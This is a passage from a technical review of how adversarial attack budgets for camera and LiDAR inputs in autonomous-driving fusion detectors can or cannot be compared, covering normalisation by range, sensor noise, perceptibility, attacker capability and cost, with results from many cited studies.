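They then trained the models adversarially, at ε = 2 and γ = 0.3 m. Early fusion's clean mAP fell from 0.361 to 0.200 after training on full-image attacks and to 0.301 after training on attacks on the full point cloud. The fusion model trained on image attacks therefore did worse on clean data than the LiDAR-only model, which scored 0.238.

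### Findings within one unit and across two

Most of the study's findings compare two models, or one model before and after training, under the same attack. These comparisons need no conversion rate.

| Finding | What the comparison holds fixed | Needs a conversion rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion models resist single-sensor attacks better than single-sensor models | ε for camera attacks, γ for LiDAR attacks | No |
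| Before adversarial training, early fusion resists full-image attacks better than late fusion | ε | No |
| Training on full-image attacks makes early fusion less robust to all but the strongest image attacks | ε | No |
| Training on full-LiDAR attacks makes early fusion more robust to them | γ | No |
| Training on one sensor's attacks tends to weaken the model against attacks on the other | The attack on the other sensor | No |
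| This side effect is milder after LiDAR training than after image training | Nothing shared | Yes |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. To show that image training harms LiDAR robustness, Wang and colleagues attacked the LiDAR with the same γ, measured in metres, before and after the training, and the score was lower afterwards. They also attacked the camera before and after LiDAR training, with the budget measured in levels both times, and the score was usually lower afterwards.

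Calling one side effect milder means comparing a loss under LiDAR attacks with a loss under camera attacks, and training at 2 levels with training at 0.3 m. LiDAR training with γ = 0.6 m might have harmed camera robustness just as much. The remark fairly describes what happened at the budgets used, but it doesn't show that LiDAR training has inherently milder side effects.

The clean scores invite a similar mistake. Image training cost early fusion 0.161 mAP on Waymo and LiDAR training cost it 0.060, so hardening the camera looks far more expensive. On KITTI, with the same two training budgets, the order reversed. Early fusion fell from 0.478 to 0.411 after image training, a loss of 0.067, and to 0.398 after LiDAR training, a loss of 0.080. Late fusion ended at 0.403 either way. (The KITTI models started from the Waymo weights, so the dataset wasn't the only thing that changed.)

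A comparison with the budgets held fixed gave more consistent results. Training on attacks confined to the boxes around cars reduced clean accuracy less than training on attacks over the whole input. On KITTI, this was true in all eleven comparisons, which covered five models and image, LiDAR and joint training.

Even with a shared unit, a result may not carry over to new data. On KITTI, the early-fusion model was extremely robust to LiDAR attacks, much more so than on Waymo. Wang and colleagues suspect that it relied less on LiDAR on KITTI. A fusion model that used no LiDAR data would get a perfect result in any LiDAR attack test, at any γ. Testers comparing fusion models within one sensor should therefore also check how much performance each model loses without that sensor's data, to distinguish models that resist the attack from models that don't use the sensor.

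### What has to match besides the unit

Two models can face attacks with the same norm and the same ε and still not face the same attack. *RESBev* is about making bird's-eye-view models, which map the scene from above, more robust. *RESBev* (2026) uses camera budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and its PGD attack also gets more steps as the budget grows:

| Severity | ε (levels) | Step size (levels) | Steps | Steps × step size (levels) |
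|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 15 |

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. At the lowest severity, a pixel's perturbation that starts at −1 can reach only +0.5 in five steps, so the attack can't always reach the far edge of its budget. At the other two severities it can. Comparing two models at one severity is fair, since the budget and search are the same for both. A drop in a model's score from severity 1 to severity 3 is harder to interpret, because it combines the effects of a larger budget and a more thorough search. Two attacks with the same budget of ε = 1 also differ if one runs five steps and the other fifty.

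The choice of norm also affects comparisons within one sensor. Gkillas and colleagues attacked LENet, a LiDAR segmentation model, and measured its mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions averaged over the classes. On SemanticKITTI, the score fell from 64.7 to 41.7 under the strongest ℓ2 attack and to 34.7 under the strongest ℓ∞ attack. But the ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets every cell of the range image change by about 14 times as much as the ℓ2 budget of 9 does when spread evenly, so the lower score doesn't show that LENet is weaker against ℓ∞ attacks in general. The comparison depends on the budgets the testers chose for each norm. Comparing LENet with CENet and FIDNet, which they also tested, avoids this problem when the norm and budget are the same for all three.

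LiDAR comparisons also have to use the same kind of attack. Chandorkar and colleagues found that detectors that sort the point cloud into vertical columns were very robust to shifted points but susceptible to added ones.

Comparisons within one sensor are still valid when a study uses one budget for everything. Liao and colleagues used the same ε for photographs and point clouds. They can rank three encoders on photographs, since each encoder faced the same change in the same pixels, but they can't use that ε to rank photographs against point clouds.

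### Curves for one sensor

A single budget can still mislead within one sensor, because two models may change places as ε grows. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by attacking every model at seven values of ε with ten-step PGD. Their results for the two fusion models, in NDS, were:

| ε (levels) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 70.9 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 55.2 | 51.4 | 51.3 |
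| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 57.7 | 50.1 | 43.3 | 38.6 | 36.1 |

BEVFusion is slightly better on clean data, but TransFusion is ahead at every attack budget tested, by 1.3 points at ε = 0.1 and by 15.2 at ε = 8. We can therefore conclude that TransFusion resists this camera attack better without agreeing on the right ε.

The ranking of the camera-only models is less consistent across budgets. At ε = 0.2, BEVDepth had an NDS of 25.5 and DETR3D had 24.4. At ε = 0.5, DETR3D was well ahead, with 19.2 against 12.7. A paper that tested only one of these budgets would have given no sign that the ranking could reverse. The ranking also depends on the score. In mAP, DETR3D did not overtake BEVDepth at any attacked budget, although DETR3D was better on clean data. None of these comparisons requires a budget in metres.

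### A grid for both sensors

Attacking both sensors at once requires two budgets, so the results form a grid instead of a curve. Zhu and colleagues tested the two fusion models with every combination of four ℓ∞ budgets for the image and four for the point cloud, again using ten-step PGD.

They found that TransFusion was more robust to attacks on images alone, while BEVFusion was more robust to attacks on point clouds alone. When they attacked both, BEVFusion tended to be more vulnerable. Their explanation is that BEVFusion merges image and point-cloud features before it proposes any objects, whereas TransFusion makes its first proposals from the point cloud alone. A corrupted image therefore damages BEVFusion's proposals from the start and also makes the model less robust to changes in the points.

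A single joint robustness score for each model, computed from such a grid, would depend on which pairs of budgets the tester included. Suppose two invented fusion models, A and B, both start at 70 NDS. Model A loses 2 points per intensity level and 6 per centimetre of point movement, while model B loses 4 points per level and 4 per centimetre. Each model's total loss is the sum of its two losses. Each cell gives A's score and then B's.

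| | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 cm | 70 / 70 | 68 / 66 | 66 / 62 | 62 / 54 |
| γ = 1 cm | 64 / 66 | 62 / 62 | 60 / 58 | 56 / 50 |
| γ = 2 cm | 58 / 62 | 56 / 58 | 54 / 54 | 50 / 46 |
| γ = 4 cm | 46 / 54 | 44 / 50 | 42 / 46 | 38 / 38 |

One tester raises the two budgets together at half a centimetre per level, going through the cells (ε = 2, γ = 1 cm) and (4, 2 cm). Model A wins both, 60 to 58 and 50 to 46. Another tester goes up at 2 cm per level, through (1, 2 cm) and (2, 4 cm), and model B wins both, 58 to 56 and 46 to 42. Both testers ran joint attacks on the same two models and both would report a clear winner. The models tie only along the path of 1 cm per level. (This isn't a break-even rate, because the models tie here, not the sensors.)

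Averaging over the whole grid doesn't help, because the spacing of the budgets implicitly sets a conversion rate between the two sensors. With the budgets in the table, both models average 56. If the tester had used LiDAR budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8 cm instead, B would have won by 49 to 45.5. With 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 cm, A would have won by 61.25 to 59.5.

The real models show the same pattern at the edges, where TransFusion scores higher when only the camera is attacked and BEVFusion scores higher when only the LiDAR is. If their scores change gradually with the budgets, they must tie at some mix between those extremes, and which model a tester prefers will depend on which side of that mix the chosen budgets fall. The finding that BEVFusion tends to be weaker under joint attacks is therefore specific to the sixteen combinations in the grid. BEVFusion might have scored higher than TransFusion on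 a grid with larger LiDAR budgets and smaller camera budgets.

A joint ranking avoids this problem if one model is ahead in every cell, because then it wins on every path. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a result of this kind. Its defence runs a model on many random samples of the input, takes a vote, and guarantees that the answer can't change if the attacker alters at most r₁ elements of one input and r₂ of the other. In one test, a network finds the road from a colour image and a LiDAR depth image, and the elements are pixels. In another, a network recognises emotions from video and sound, and the elements are frames. The paper reports the guarantees along fixed paths, with r₂ equal to 1, 2, 3 or 4 times r₁, and separately tests cases where r₁ is larger than r₂.

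Their method beat the earlier randomized ablation method at every combination of r₁ and r₂ they compared. With eight altered frames in both the video and the sound, it guaranteed correct answers for more than 40% of the test samples, while randomized ablation guaranteed none. The ranking doesn't depend on how a video frame compares with an audio frame.

The paths are harder to interpret. Wang, Fu and colleagues say that r₁ and r₂ allow a direct comparison of the attacker's power in the road test, because both images have 375 by 1,242 pixels. Equal pixel counts are a reasonable convention, but they leave out how much each pixel changes, and an altered depth pixel might change from 5 m to 50 m. In the emotion test, equal counts are also very different fractions of the two inputs, since eight frames are 7.4% of the 108 video frames and 0.01% of the 79,380 audio frames.

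### Joint attacks in recent work

Separate budgets are still used, both in driving and in other fields. *Band Together* (2026), which studies attacks that promote chosen items to users, sets one bound on changes to the visual features and another on changes to the text features. Separate bounds are easy to set, but the tester also has to attack both inputs together, because separate results for each sensor don't determine what a joint attack will do. The losses in the invented models above added up, but BEVFusion's apparently don't, if a damaged image makes it more sensitive to moved points.

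Yang, Wang and colleagues attacked DAL, a camera-LiDAR detector, in a driving simulator (*Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*). For the camera, they put adversarial patches on vehicles and pedestrians. For the LiDAR, they optimised the shape of an attached object to hide the vehicle or pedestrian carrying it. Neither attack has a budget in levels or metres that could be matched to the other's. With the patches alone, DAL's mAP was 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians. Adding the LiDAR attack reduced both to 0.00.

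Yang and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to reach every sensor to succeed completely. They show that the patches alone weren't enough, but they give no score for the LiDAR attack alone, so the drop to zero might come from the combination or mostly from the object. A grid with just two budgets per sensor, zero and full, would have included that score.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point mathematically. It studies filters that decide whether a picture with a caption is harmful. The picture and caption can each be harmless alone but harmful together. The attacker has a budget d for changes to the text's tokens (the units of text that a model reads) and a budget ε for changes to the image, measured in ℓ2 distance.

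The method, randomized smoothing, averages the filter's decisions over many randomly altered copies of the input. If the average is far enough from the threshold, no attack within a certain budget can push it across. Delattre and colleagues proved that a guarantee for the text and a guarantee for the image can't simply be combined. An attack can stay within both limits and still break the joint guarantee, because each change uses up part of the same safety margin. They also reject measuring both changes with a single norm, which they say fails to capture the joint worst case.

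Their guarantee uses two budgets. For each text budget d, they compute the largest image budget ε at which the decision provably stays the same. This ε never increases as d grows. Plotting ε against d gives a boundary, with each budget in its own unit.

A tester could report a fusion detector the same way, by giving the largest camera budget at which it stays above some score for each LiDAR budget. For a minimum of 50 NDS, the two invented models would look like this:

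| LiDAR budget γ | Largest ε for model A | Largest ε for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 10 levels | 5 levels |
| 1 cm | 7 levels | 4 levels |
| 2 cm | 4 levels | 3 levels |
| 3 cm | 1 level | 2 levels |

Model A is safer if the attacker can move points by at most 2.5 cm, and model B is safer beyond that. This comparison doesn't use a path or an average. The boundary depends on the minimum score, but that is a requirement on the detector that a carmaker can state and defend, and setting it doesn't require converting levels into centimetres. For a real detector, the boundary would also be based on attacks rather than a proof, so a stronger attack could move it inwards.

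### Choosing which sensor to protect first

Keeping two budgets doesn't tell an engineer who has the time and money to harden only one sensor which one to choose. The engineer will still have to choose, even if researchers call the two perturbations incomparable, and the choice will imply a judgement about how 2 levels compare with 10 cm. An explicit conversion rate would at least expose that judgement to criticism. To the engineer, researchers who keep two budgets seem to avoid being wrong by not answering the question.

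This seems to me the most serious problem with the approach, and some researchers go further. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues shift an attack's budget toward the more vulnerable inputs during training, so they have to decide which inputs those are. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each sensor its own strength settings and attack one at a time, and still conclude that the camera is the more vulnerable sensor.

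The best reply is that the engineer knows who the attacker is, which the attack test doesn't specify. Suppose the engineer expects someone who can change pixels by up to 4 levels or move points by up to 1 cm. These limits come from a view of the attacker's equipment and access, so nobody has to convert one into the other. Model A would lose 8 points to the camera attack and 6 to the LiDAR attack, and model B would lose 16 and 4. Both losses are in NDS, so the engineer can compare them and should start with the camera for either model.

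The advice depends on the estimate of how far the attacker can move LiDAR points. If the attacker can in fact move them by 2 cm, model A loses 12 points to the LiDAR attack and the LiDAR should come first. For model B, the camera stays first until the attacker can move points by 4 cm. An engineer with only a rough estimate can therefore be fairly confident about the advice for B but much less confident about A.

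A second reply is that the weaker sensor isn't necessarily the one to work on. The choice should depend on how much a defence improves the car, and Wang and colleagues found defences that made things worse. Suppose an engineer had correctly identified the camera as the weak point of the early-fusion model and had trained the model on full-image attacks at ε = 2. On Waymo, the model would have lost nearly half its clean mAP and become less robust to LiDAR attacks and to most of the camera attacks that the training was meant to stop.

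Comparing the candidate defences would have caught this, and each comparison uses only one sensor's unit. The engineer tests the original model and each hardened version on clean data, then under the same camera attacks, then under the same LiDAR attacks. Wang and colleagues did this for training on both sensors at once, which gave better results than training on either alone. The early-fusion model became slightly more robust than the original to attacks on the full image and on the full point cloud. Joint training almost always worked better with attacks confined to car boxes. An engineer who can train on both sensors at once may not have to prioritise one.

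Neither reply helps an engineer who knows nothing about the attacker and must choose between one camera defence and one LiDAR defence. That engineer can still get a conditional answer. A camera attack at ε = 1 lowers BEVFusion's NDS by 21.3 points, so if an attacker can manage that, the camera defence takes priority unless the same attacker can also move LiDAR points far enough to lower NDS by more. An unconditional ranking requires information about attackers, and picking a conversion rate for convenience would only hide that this information is missing.

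## Dividing each budget by a reference quantity

Some testers divide each budget by a reference quantity in the same units, which are intensity levels for the camera and metres for LiDAR. The results have no units, so the testers can compare them. The reference quantity could be the numerical range of the data, the sensor's noise, the smallest change that a person would notice, or the largest change that an attacker can make or afford.

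If the reference quantities are R_cam and R_lid, two budgets count as equal when

ε ÷ R_cam = γ ÷ R_lid

Rearranging gives the conversion rate γ ÷ ε = R_lid ÷ R_cam. For a pixel range of 255 levels and a scanner range of 120 m, the rate is 120 ÷ 255 = 0.47 m per level. Testers who divide are therefore still using a conversion rate, but they have a reason for it, and readers can judge whether it suits the comparison.

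### Numerical range

The numerical range is the easiest reference quantity to find because it requires no measurements or theory of the attacker. Dividing by it gives the same result whether distances are in metres or centimetres. For pixels, the range is also a limit, since values cannot fall outside it.

A camera budget of ε = 2 is 0.78% of the pixel range. A LiDAR budget of 0.3 m is 0.25% of a 120 m sensor range, so the camera budget looks about three times as large. But 0.3 m is 7.5% of the length of a 4 m car, so by that measure the LiDAR budget looks almost ten times as large. The two percentages are equal if the LiDAR divisor is about 38 m.

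*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, lists nine scanners with maximum ranges from 9 m to 300 m. The 9 m scanner is the only one on which 0.3 m would be a larger share of the maximum range than ε = 2 is of the pixel range. Replacing a VLP-16 (100 m) with a VLS-128 (300 m) would cut the LiDAR budget from 0.3% to 0.1% of the maximum range, even though the attack could still move every point just as far.

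Dividing the LiDAR budget by the size of a car seems more relevant to detection, but the camera budget then needs a matching divisor, such as the contrast between the car and its background. If a grey car is 10 levels darker than the road, ε = 2 is 20% of that contrast, and the camera budget is again larger than the LiDAR budget's 7.5%. If a white car is 150 levels brighter than dark asphalt, ε = 2 is only 1.3% of the contrast. Much of the apparent gap between 0.78% and 7.5% comes from dividing the camera budget by the sensor's full range and the LiDAR budget by the size of one object.

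For signed data, the result also depends on whether the budget is divided by the maximum value or by the width of the range. Pixel values start at 0, so their maximum equals the width of their range. LiDAR coordinates run in both directions from the scanner, so a 120 m range gives values from −120 to 120 m and a width of 240 m. Dividing by the width instead of the maximum halves the LiDAR share.

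The choice of reference quantity affects a percentage reported in *TriFusion-AE* (Neogi, 2025). The model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, used here to clean up damaged point clouds. It combines LiDAR with text captions and with depth maps estimated from camera images. Neogi gives the range of the LiDAR values as −255 to 255 and describes an attack with ε = 70 as about 28% noise, "a strong but reasonable perturbation". That percentage comes from dividing 70 by 255. Dividing by the full width of the range, 510, gives 13.7%.

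The 255 may not be a distance. The model takes four channels, which appear to be the three coordinates and the strength of the returning laser pulse. Seven of the nine scanners that Guesmi and Shafique list can't reach 255 m, whereas 255 is a common maximum for pulse strength. If the coordinates are in metres, as they are in the original nuScenes files, a budget of 70 lets a point move up to 70 m along each axis, or 121 m in total. That is about the full reach of many scanners, but expressing the budget as 28% makes it sound moderate.

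Neogi's comparison of two models doesn't depend on the percentage, because it uses the same ε for both. Under FGSM at ε = 1, the fusion model, TriFusion-AE, did worse than a LiDAR-only autoencoder, with a mean squared reconstruction error of 205 against 154. At ε = 60 it did much better, with an error of 279 against 3,710.

### Budgets in range images

Range normalisation is also common in attacks on range images, where changing a cell moves a point along its beam. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) directly limits the change to each cell, because projecting moved 3D points onto the grid adds rounding errors that can weaken the attack.

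Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, tested FGSM with budgets of 0.016, 0.063 and 0.120, and SegPGD, a version of PGD for segmentation models, with budgets of 0.004, 0.016 and 0.120. They give no unit. The values 0.004, 0.016 and 0.063 match 1/255, 4/255 and 16/255 after rounding, so they probably come from image attacks.

The scale probably runs from −1 to 1, because Bouras and colleagues report changes of up to 2.00 for another of their attacks, and 2 is the largest change possible on that scale. A budget of 0.016 would then be 0.8% of the scale's width, almost the same share as ε = 2 for a camera image.

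Converting 0.016 to metres takes another step, because the range images came from a generator that doesn't store plain distances. *Towards Realistic Scene Generation with LiDAR Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced the generator, uses a logarithmic scale. *CrossLiDAR* (2026) writes out the full mapping from a depth d to a value v, where D is the maximum depth:

v = 2 × log₂(d + 1) ÷ log₂(D + 1) − 1

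Adding ε to v multiplies d + 1 by (D + 1)^(ε/2), so the same budget allows a larger move for a distant point than for a near one. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) instead uses a linear scale, mapping depths from 1.4 to 54 m onto the range −1 to 1, so a change of 0.016 moves a point 0.42 m at any depth.

The table shows how far each budget lets a point move away from the scanner. The logarithmic columns assume a maximum depth of 54 m, to match the linear scale.

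| Budget | Log scale, point at 5 m | Log scale, point at 10 m | Log scale, point at 40 m | Linear scale, any distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05 m | 0.09 m | 0.33 m | 0.11 m |
| 0.016 | 0.20 m | 0.36 m | 1.3 m | 0.42 m |
| 0.063 | 0.81 m | 1.5 m | 5.5 m | 1.7 m |
| 0.120 | 1.6 m | 3.0 m | 11 m | 3.2 m |

Most of these budgets allow larger moves than a γ of 0.3 m does, even though their numerical values are smaller. The distance a budget allows also depends on the maximum depth. *CrossLiDAR* cuts off depths at 20 m for some short-range scanners, and with that maximum a budget of 0.016 allows a point at 10 m to move 0.27 m instead of 0.36 m.

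If a tester treats 0.016 as equal to ε = 2 because each is about 0.8% of its range, one intensity level corresponds to about 10 cm for a point 5 m away and 67 cm for a point 40 m away. The conversion rate therefore varies with distance within a single test. This could be reasonable if distant points affect the model less or are easier to move, but the logarithm was chosen to help the generator, not to describe an attacker.

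SegPGD at 0.004 cut the mIoU of CENet, a segmentation model, by 53%, and at 0.016 by 92%. CENet's clean score was only 9.2 on generated scenes, so these reductions may not carry over to real scans. The actual changes also exceeded the small budgets. For SegPGD at 0.004, Bouras and colleagues measured a largest change of 0.028, seven times the nominal limit. Converting the nominal budget to metres would therefore understate the size of the change.

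### Sensor noise

Dividing by sensor noise has a better physical justification. A camera photographing the same scene twice gives slightly different pixel values, and a LiDAR scanner measuring the same wall twice gives slightly different distances. A model has to tolerate these errors in ordinary driving. If an attack stays within them and still causes a failure, the model is reacting to differences that the sensor can't measure reliably.

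A LiDAR budget can be divided by either of two figures given earlier, the 2 cm standard deviation from a robot simulation or the VLP-16's documented accuracy of ±3 cm. The standard deviation describes noise, which varies from one measurement to the next, while the accuracy figure can also include a constant offset that shifts every distance equally.

Camera noise depends heavily on the light. Rounding to whole levels produces an error with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29 levels, if the errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Random variation in the number of photons adds to this, and in the dark a camera usually amplifies its signal, which amplifies the noise too. The table uses illustrative values, not measurements, of 0.5 levels for a bright scene and 4 levels for a dark one.

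| Budget | Lower-noise case | Multiple of noise | Higher-noise case | Multiple of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 levels | 0.5 levels | 4 | 4 levels | 0.5 |
| ε = 8 levels | 0.5 levels | 16 | 4 levels | 2 |
| γ = 5 cm | 2 cm | 2.5 | 3 cm | 1.7 |
| γ = 10 cm | 2 cm | 5 | 3 cm | 3.3 |
| γ = 0.3 m | 2 cm | 15 | 3 cm | 10 |

By this measure, ε = 2 is a larger budget than 5 cm in the bright scene and a smaller one in the dark scene. A tester who fixes the multiple instead of ε must allow the attacker eight times as many levels at night. That makes sense for testing whether a model tolerates its own sensor, but less sense for security, since an attacker who has broken into the car's software has the same abilities at night as during the day.

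Setting the budget at a fixed multiple of sensor noise also penalises noisy sensors twice. If the multiple is two, the budget is 2 cm for a scanner whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and 10 cm for one with 5 cm. The noisier scanner already supplies worse data, and its model then has to withstand a larger attack. If the two models are otherwise equally robust, the noisier scanner's model will look weaker.

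A more basic difficulty is that noise is random and an attack is not. Consider a linear model with n inputs, all with the same weight w. Independent noise with standard deviation σ changes the output by about wσ√n, because many of the errors cancel. An attack that changes every input by σ in the most harmful direction changes it by wσn. The attack is therefore √n times as effective as noise of the same size:

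- about 1,100 times for an image with 1.2 million pixel values
- about 550 times for a cloud with 300,000 coordinates

Two attacks with budgets of one standard deviation of noise would thus have very different advantages over that noise. These ratios are only a guide, because real networks don't weight their inputs equally and many LiDAR points have no influence. But they show that matching budgets by noise multiple doesn't account for how many inputs the attacker can coordinate.

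Comparing an attack with random noise is still a useful check on a single sensor, since an attack that does less damage than noise of the same size isn't changing the input in a harmful direction. In Neogi's tests, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 60 produced errors of 3,762 for TriFusion-AE and 4,081 for the LiDAR-only model. FGSM at ε = 60 changes the values by about as much, but it produced an error of only 279 for TriFusion-AE. The LiDAR-only model's error was thirteen times as large as TriFusion-AE's under FGSM, but only 8% larger under random noise. TriFusion-AE's low error under FGSM is therefore probably due more to a weak attack than to a robust model.

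The PGD results in the same study have a similar problem. The attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, so the search could move each value by at most 0.4. At ε = 70, nearly all the perturbation came from the random start. Dividing 70 by a range or a noise level therefore doesn't measure how much the search added.

### Perceptibility

Image researchers often justify a budget by saying that people wouldn't notice the change. They make this claim precise by comparing the attack with harmless edits. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did so for their budget of 8/255 using two measures, LPIPS and SSIM. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes for two images, and is 0 when the images are identical. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and is 1 when the images are identical.

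| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop, then resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack is about eleven times as large as the JPEG change and slightly smaller than the crop. For one image, LPIPS reached 0.385, nearly six times the mean. The attack has been described as small but not strictly imperceptible, because it is visible on close inspection in a minority of the pictures. These LPIPS results are more informative than describing the attack's 8/255 budget as 3% of the pixel range.

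The same ε can produce different amounts of visual change. *VeilLens* (2026), a paper on protecting privacy in photographs, compares two attacks on street scenes, both limited to 8/255. One had 7.7 times the LPIPS of the other because it changed 99.3% of the pixels, while the other changed 61.3%. To make the two attacks equally visible, a tester would have to give them different budgets, even though both change images from the same camera.

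The measures also disagree. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports LPIPS values of about 0.24 and 0.38 for two attacks at the same ε, with SSIM around 0.96 for both. Both attacks are several times as large as the table's 8/255 attack by LPIPS, but smaller by SSIM. The studies used different pictures, which may explain some of the disagreement. The paper also found that JPEG compression scored well on LPIPS despite leaving obvious defects.

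Perceptibility is even harder to apply to point clouds, and Sun and colleagues reject it and base their limits on the attacker's equipment instead. *Hi-ALPS* (2025), a robustness test of six LiDAR detectors, however, treats imperceptibility as a basic requirement. It measures the change with the Chamfer distance and the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a point in one cloud and the nearest point in the other.

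In some of the *Hi-ALPS* tests, the size of the detector's predicted box limits how far a point can shift, so a detector that predicts larger boxes is tested with a larger limit. The distances measure the resulting change in the point cloud, but they don't establish that a person would fail to notice it, and they aren't on the same scale as LPIPS.

A tester could try to build that scale by showing people attacked photographs and attacked point clouds and finding the ε and γ at which half of them notice the perturbation. This would give a conversion rate in metres per level. But the rate would depend on how large the points were on the screen, how the software coloured them and whether people could rotate the view, none of which affects the detector.

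A more useful counterpart for LiDAR may be whether an automatic check would detect the attack. Sun and colleagues found that about 60 false points could make a detector report a car a few metres ahead, where a real car would return about 2,000 points. Laser beams still pass through most of the space that the false car would fill. Their defence, CARLO, checks for this empty space and cut the mean success rate of their attack from around 80% to 5.5%.

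CARLO doesn't yield a budget in metres, though. It divides space into cells 25 cm wide, so moving real points by a few centimetres would usually leave them in the same cells. The check can detect physically impossible objects, but it would probably miss almost all of the small displacements that γ limits. Another check might detect those displacements but miss the false car. "Noticeable" therefore has to be defined relative to a particular check, just as it has to be defined for images relative to a particular viewer or measure.

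Bouras and colleagues show that a perturbation with a larger maximum change can be less noticeable. Besides using FGSM and SegPGD, they generated altered range images with no limit on the change to any cell. At a moderate setting, the largest change was 1.98, or 99% of the scale, but by a statistical measure of realism the images were about as close to real scans as unattacked generated ones. FGSM at 0.120 changed each cell by far less but covered the image in visible noise. Dividing by the numerical range would therefore rank the two attacks in the opposite order from dividing by realism.

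### What the attacker can do

For a security test, the natural reference is the most the attacker can do to each sensor. Attacks at 50% of that maximum on the camera and on the LiDAR would at least have a common meaning. However, attackers' limits often aren't limits on ε or γ.

Because a LiDAR scanner times its pulses, an attacker with a laser can move a point by sending a false pulse and choosing its delay. Moving a point by a distance Δd along the beam requires a change in timing of

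Δt = 2 × Δd ÷ c

where c is the speed of light. A shift of 10 cm takes 0.67 nanoseconds and a shift of 10 m takes 67 nanoseconds. The longer shift may even be easier, because it requires less precise timing. Most of the γ values in digital attacks are finer than the 10 cm precision of the equipment that Sun and colleagues used. For this attacker, a displacement budget excludes the easy attacks and allows the difficult ones.

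*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) uses limits closer to how a laser attack works. The attacker may remove points or move them along their original beams, but not sideways. The budget is the number of frustums the attacker may select. Each frustum is a wedge of space one degree wide extending from the scanner, and the attacker may change any of the target's points inside a selected frustum.

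You et al. attacked cars 5 to 8 m ahead, using a map of which parts of a car most influence the detector. On KITTI, changing the 30 most influential frustums reduced the PointPillars detector's recall to zero, while it took 50 randomly chosen frustums to do the same. An angular budget relates to a physical limit, since attacking a wide area can overheat the laser. But You et al. say they weren't trying to imitate a specific device, so 30 frustums is not a measurement of what a real device can do.

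A fixed angle also covers more of a distant object than of a near one. The back of a car 1.8 m wide spans about 16 degrees at 6.5 m and less than 3 degrees at 40 m. An attacker with a budget of three frustums could hide the distant car completely but would leave most of the near one untouched. This budget has no equivalent in intensity levels. The closest match for a camera would limit the part of the image that an attacker can reach, but not how much the pixels in it change.

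### Shares of pixels and points

MMCert counts changed elements, which gives the two sensors a similar kind of limit and also covers added and deleted points. Dividing each count by the total number of elements turns it into a fraction.

Suppose an attacker can add 200 false points to a cloud of 100,000, which is 0.2%. The same share of a 640 by 640 image is 819 pixels, or a square about 29 pixels wide. This comparison is easy to understand and needs neither metres nor intensity levels, but it ignores the size of each change. An attack at ε = 2 that shifts every pixel slightly changes 100% of the pixels, while a black square over a distant pedestrian may change 0.2%.

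Changing the same number of elements can also have different effects, depending on the type of change. In the emotion-recognition test, Wang, Fu and colleagues compared attacks that modified, added or deleted ten video frames and ten audio frames. MMCert could guarantee correct answers for none of the test samples under modification, more than 40% under addition and more than 60% under deletion. A modification removes a real element and inserts a false one, so it counts as one change but involves two. Likewise, moving ten LiDAR points may not have the same effect as deleting ten.

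MMCert lets the defender choose how many elements to sample from each sensor, so an estimate of the attacker's ability can improve the defence. In the road test, when the attacker could alter more depth pixels than colour pixels, sampling fewer depth pixels and more colour pixels gave stronger guarantees. The older method, randomized ablation, pools both inputs in one list and samples the same share of each on average, so it can't adjust when one sensor is known to be more exposed.

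### Cost as a common currency

All these limits could be expressed in money. In the cost budgets for bank fraud described earlier, Kireev and colleagues allow the cost of a change to take almost any form. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and costs can add up as the attacker changes more features. For driving, a cost model could include the laser, the time needed to aim it and the work of breaking into the camera's software.

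In a hypothetical example, breaking into the software costs $20,000 and lets the attacker change pixels by any amount. A laser that can add as many as 200 points to the LiDAR point cloud costs $5,000. With $10,000, an attacker can use the laser but can't change the camera images. With $20,000, the attacker can do either, and with $25,000, both. A tester can then measure how much damage an attacker can do with each budget.

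This comparison is meaningful, but it doesn't produce a conversion rate between ε and γ. The attacker's cost depends on the method of attack. Once the attacker has paid for access, raising ε by an intensity level or γ by a metre costs nothing more. A cost budget therefore leads to a list of attacks to test, and that list may not include ε or γ.

Estimating the prices is the main obstacle. A lower bound on the attacker's costs is enough to decide whether one system is safe enough, but not to rank two sensors. In the example above, a defender might be able to show only that the software attack costs at least $4,000 and the laser attack at least $4,500. Both bounds are correct, but they rank the attacks in the wrong order.

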